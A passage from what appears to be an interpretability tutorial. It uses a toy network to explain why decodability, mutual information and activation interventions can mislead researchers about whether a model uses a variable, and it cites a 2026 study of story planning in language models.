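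The least realistic entry in the original table is the 0 for c. A typical language model gives every prompt its own activation, so it would keep some trace of c. We can imitate this by letting unit 2 compute b + 0.001c. The output doesn't change, but the eight inputs now produce eight different states, and the mutual information between the layer and c rises from 0 to 1 bit. Logistic decoders still recover almost nothing about c. The values of unit 2 are 0, 0.001, 1 and 1.001, and c alternates between 0 and 1 across them, so no single weighted sum separates c = 0 from c = 1.

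We also knew the only reader in advance. If the network had a second output that copied unit 2, the network would use b, but a researcher who recorded only the original output would miss this. In a large model, the information may have many readers, and some may respond only on inputs the researcher didn't try.

Finally, we could set either unit to exactly 0 or 1 without disturbing the other. In a real layer, where directions can overlap, changing what carries b might also change what carries a, and b would then appear to be in use. Because of such problems with interventions, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models plan stories, separately reports whether a future event can be decoded and whether steering the activations changes the events in the story.
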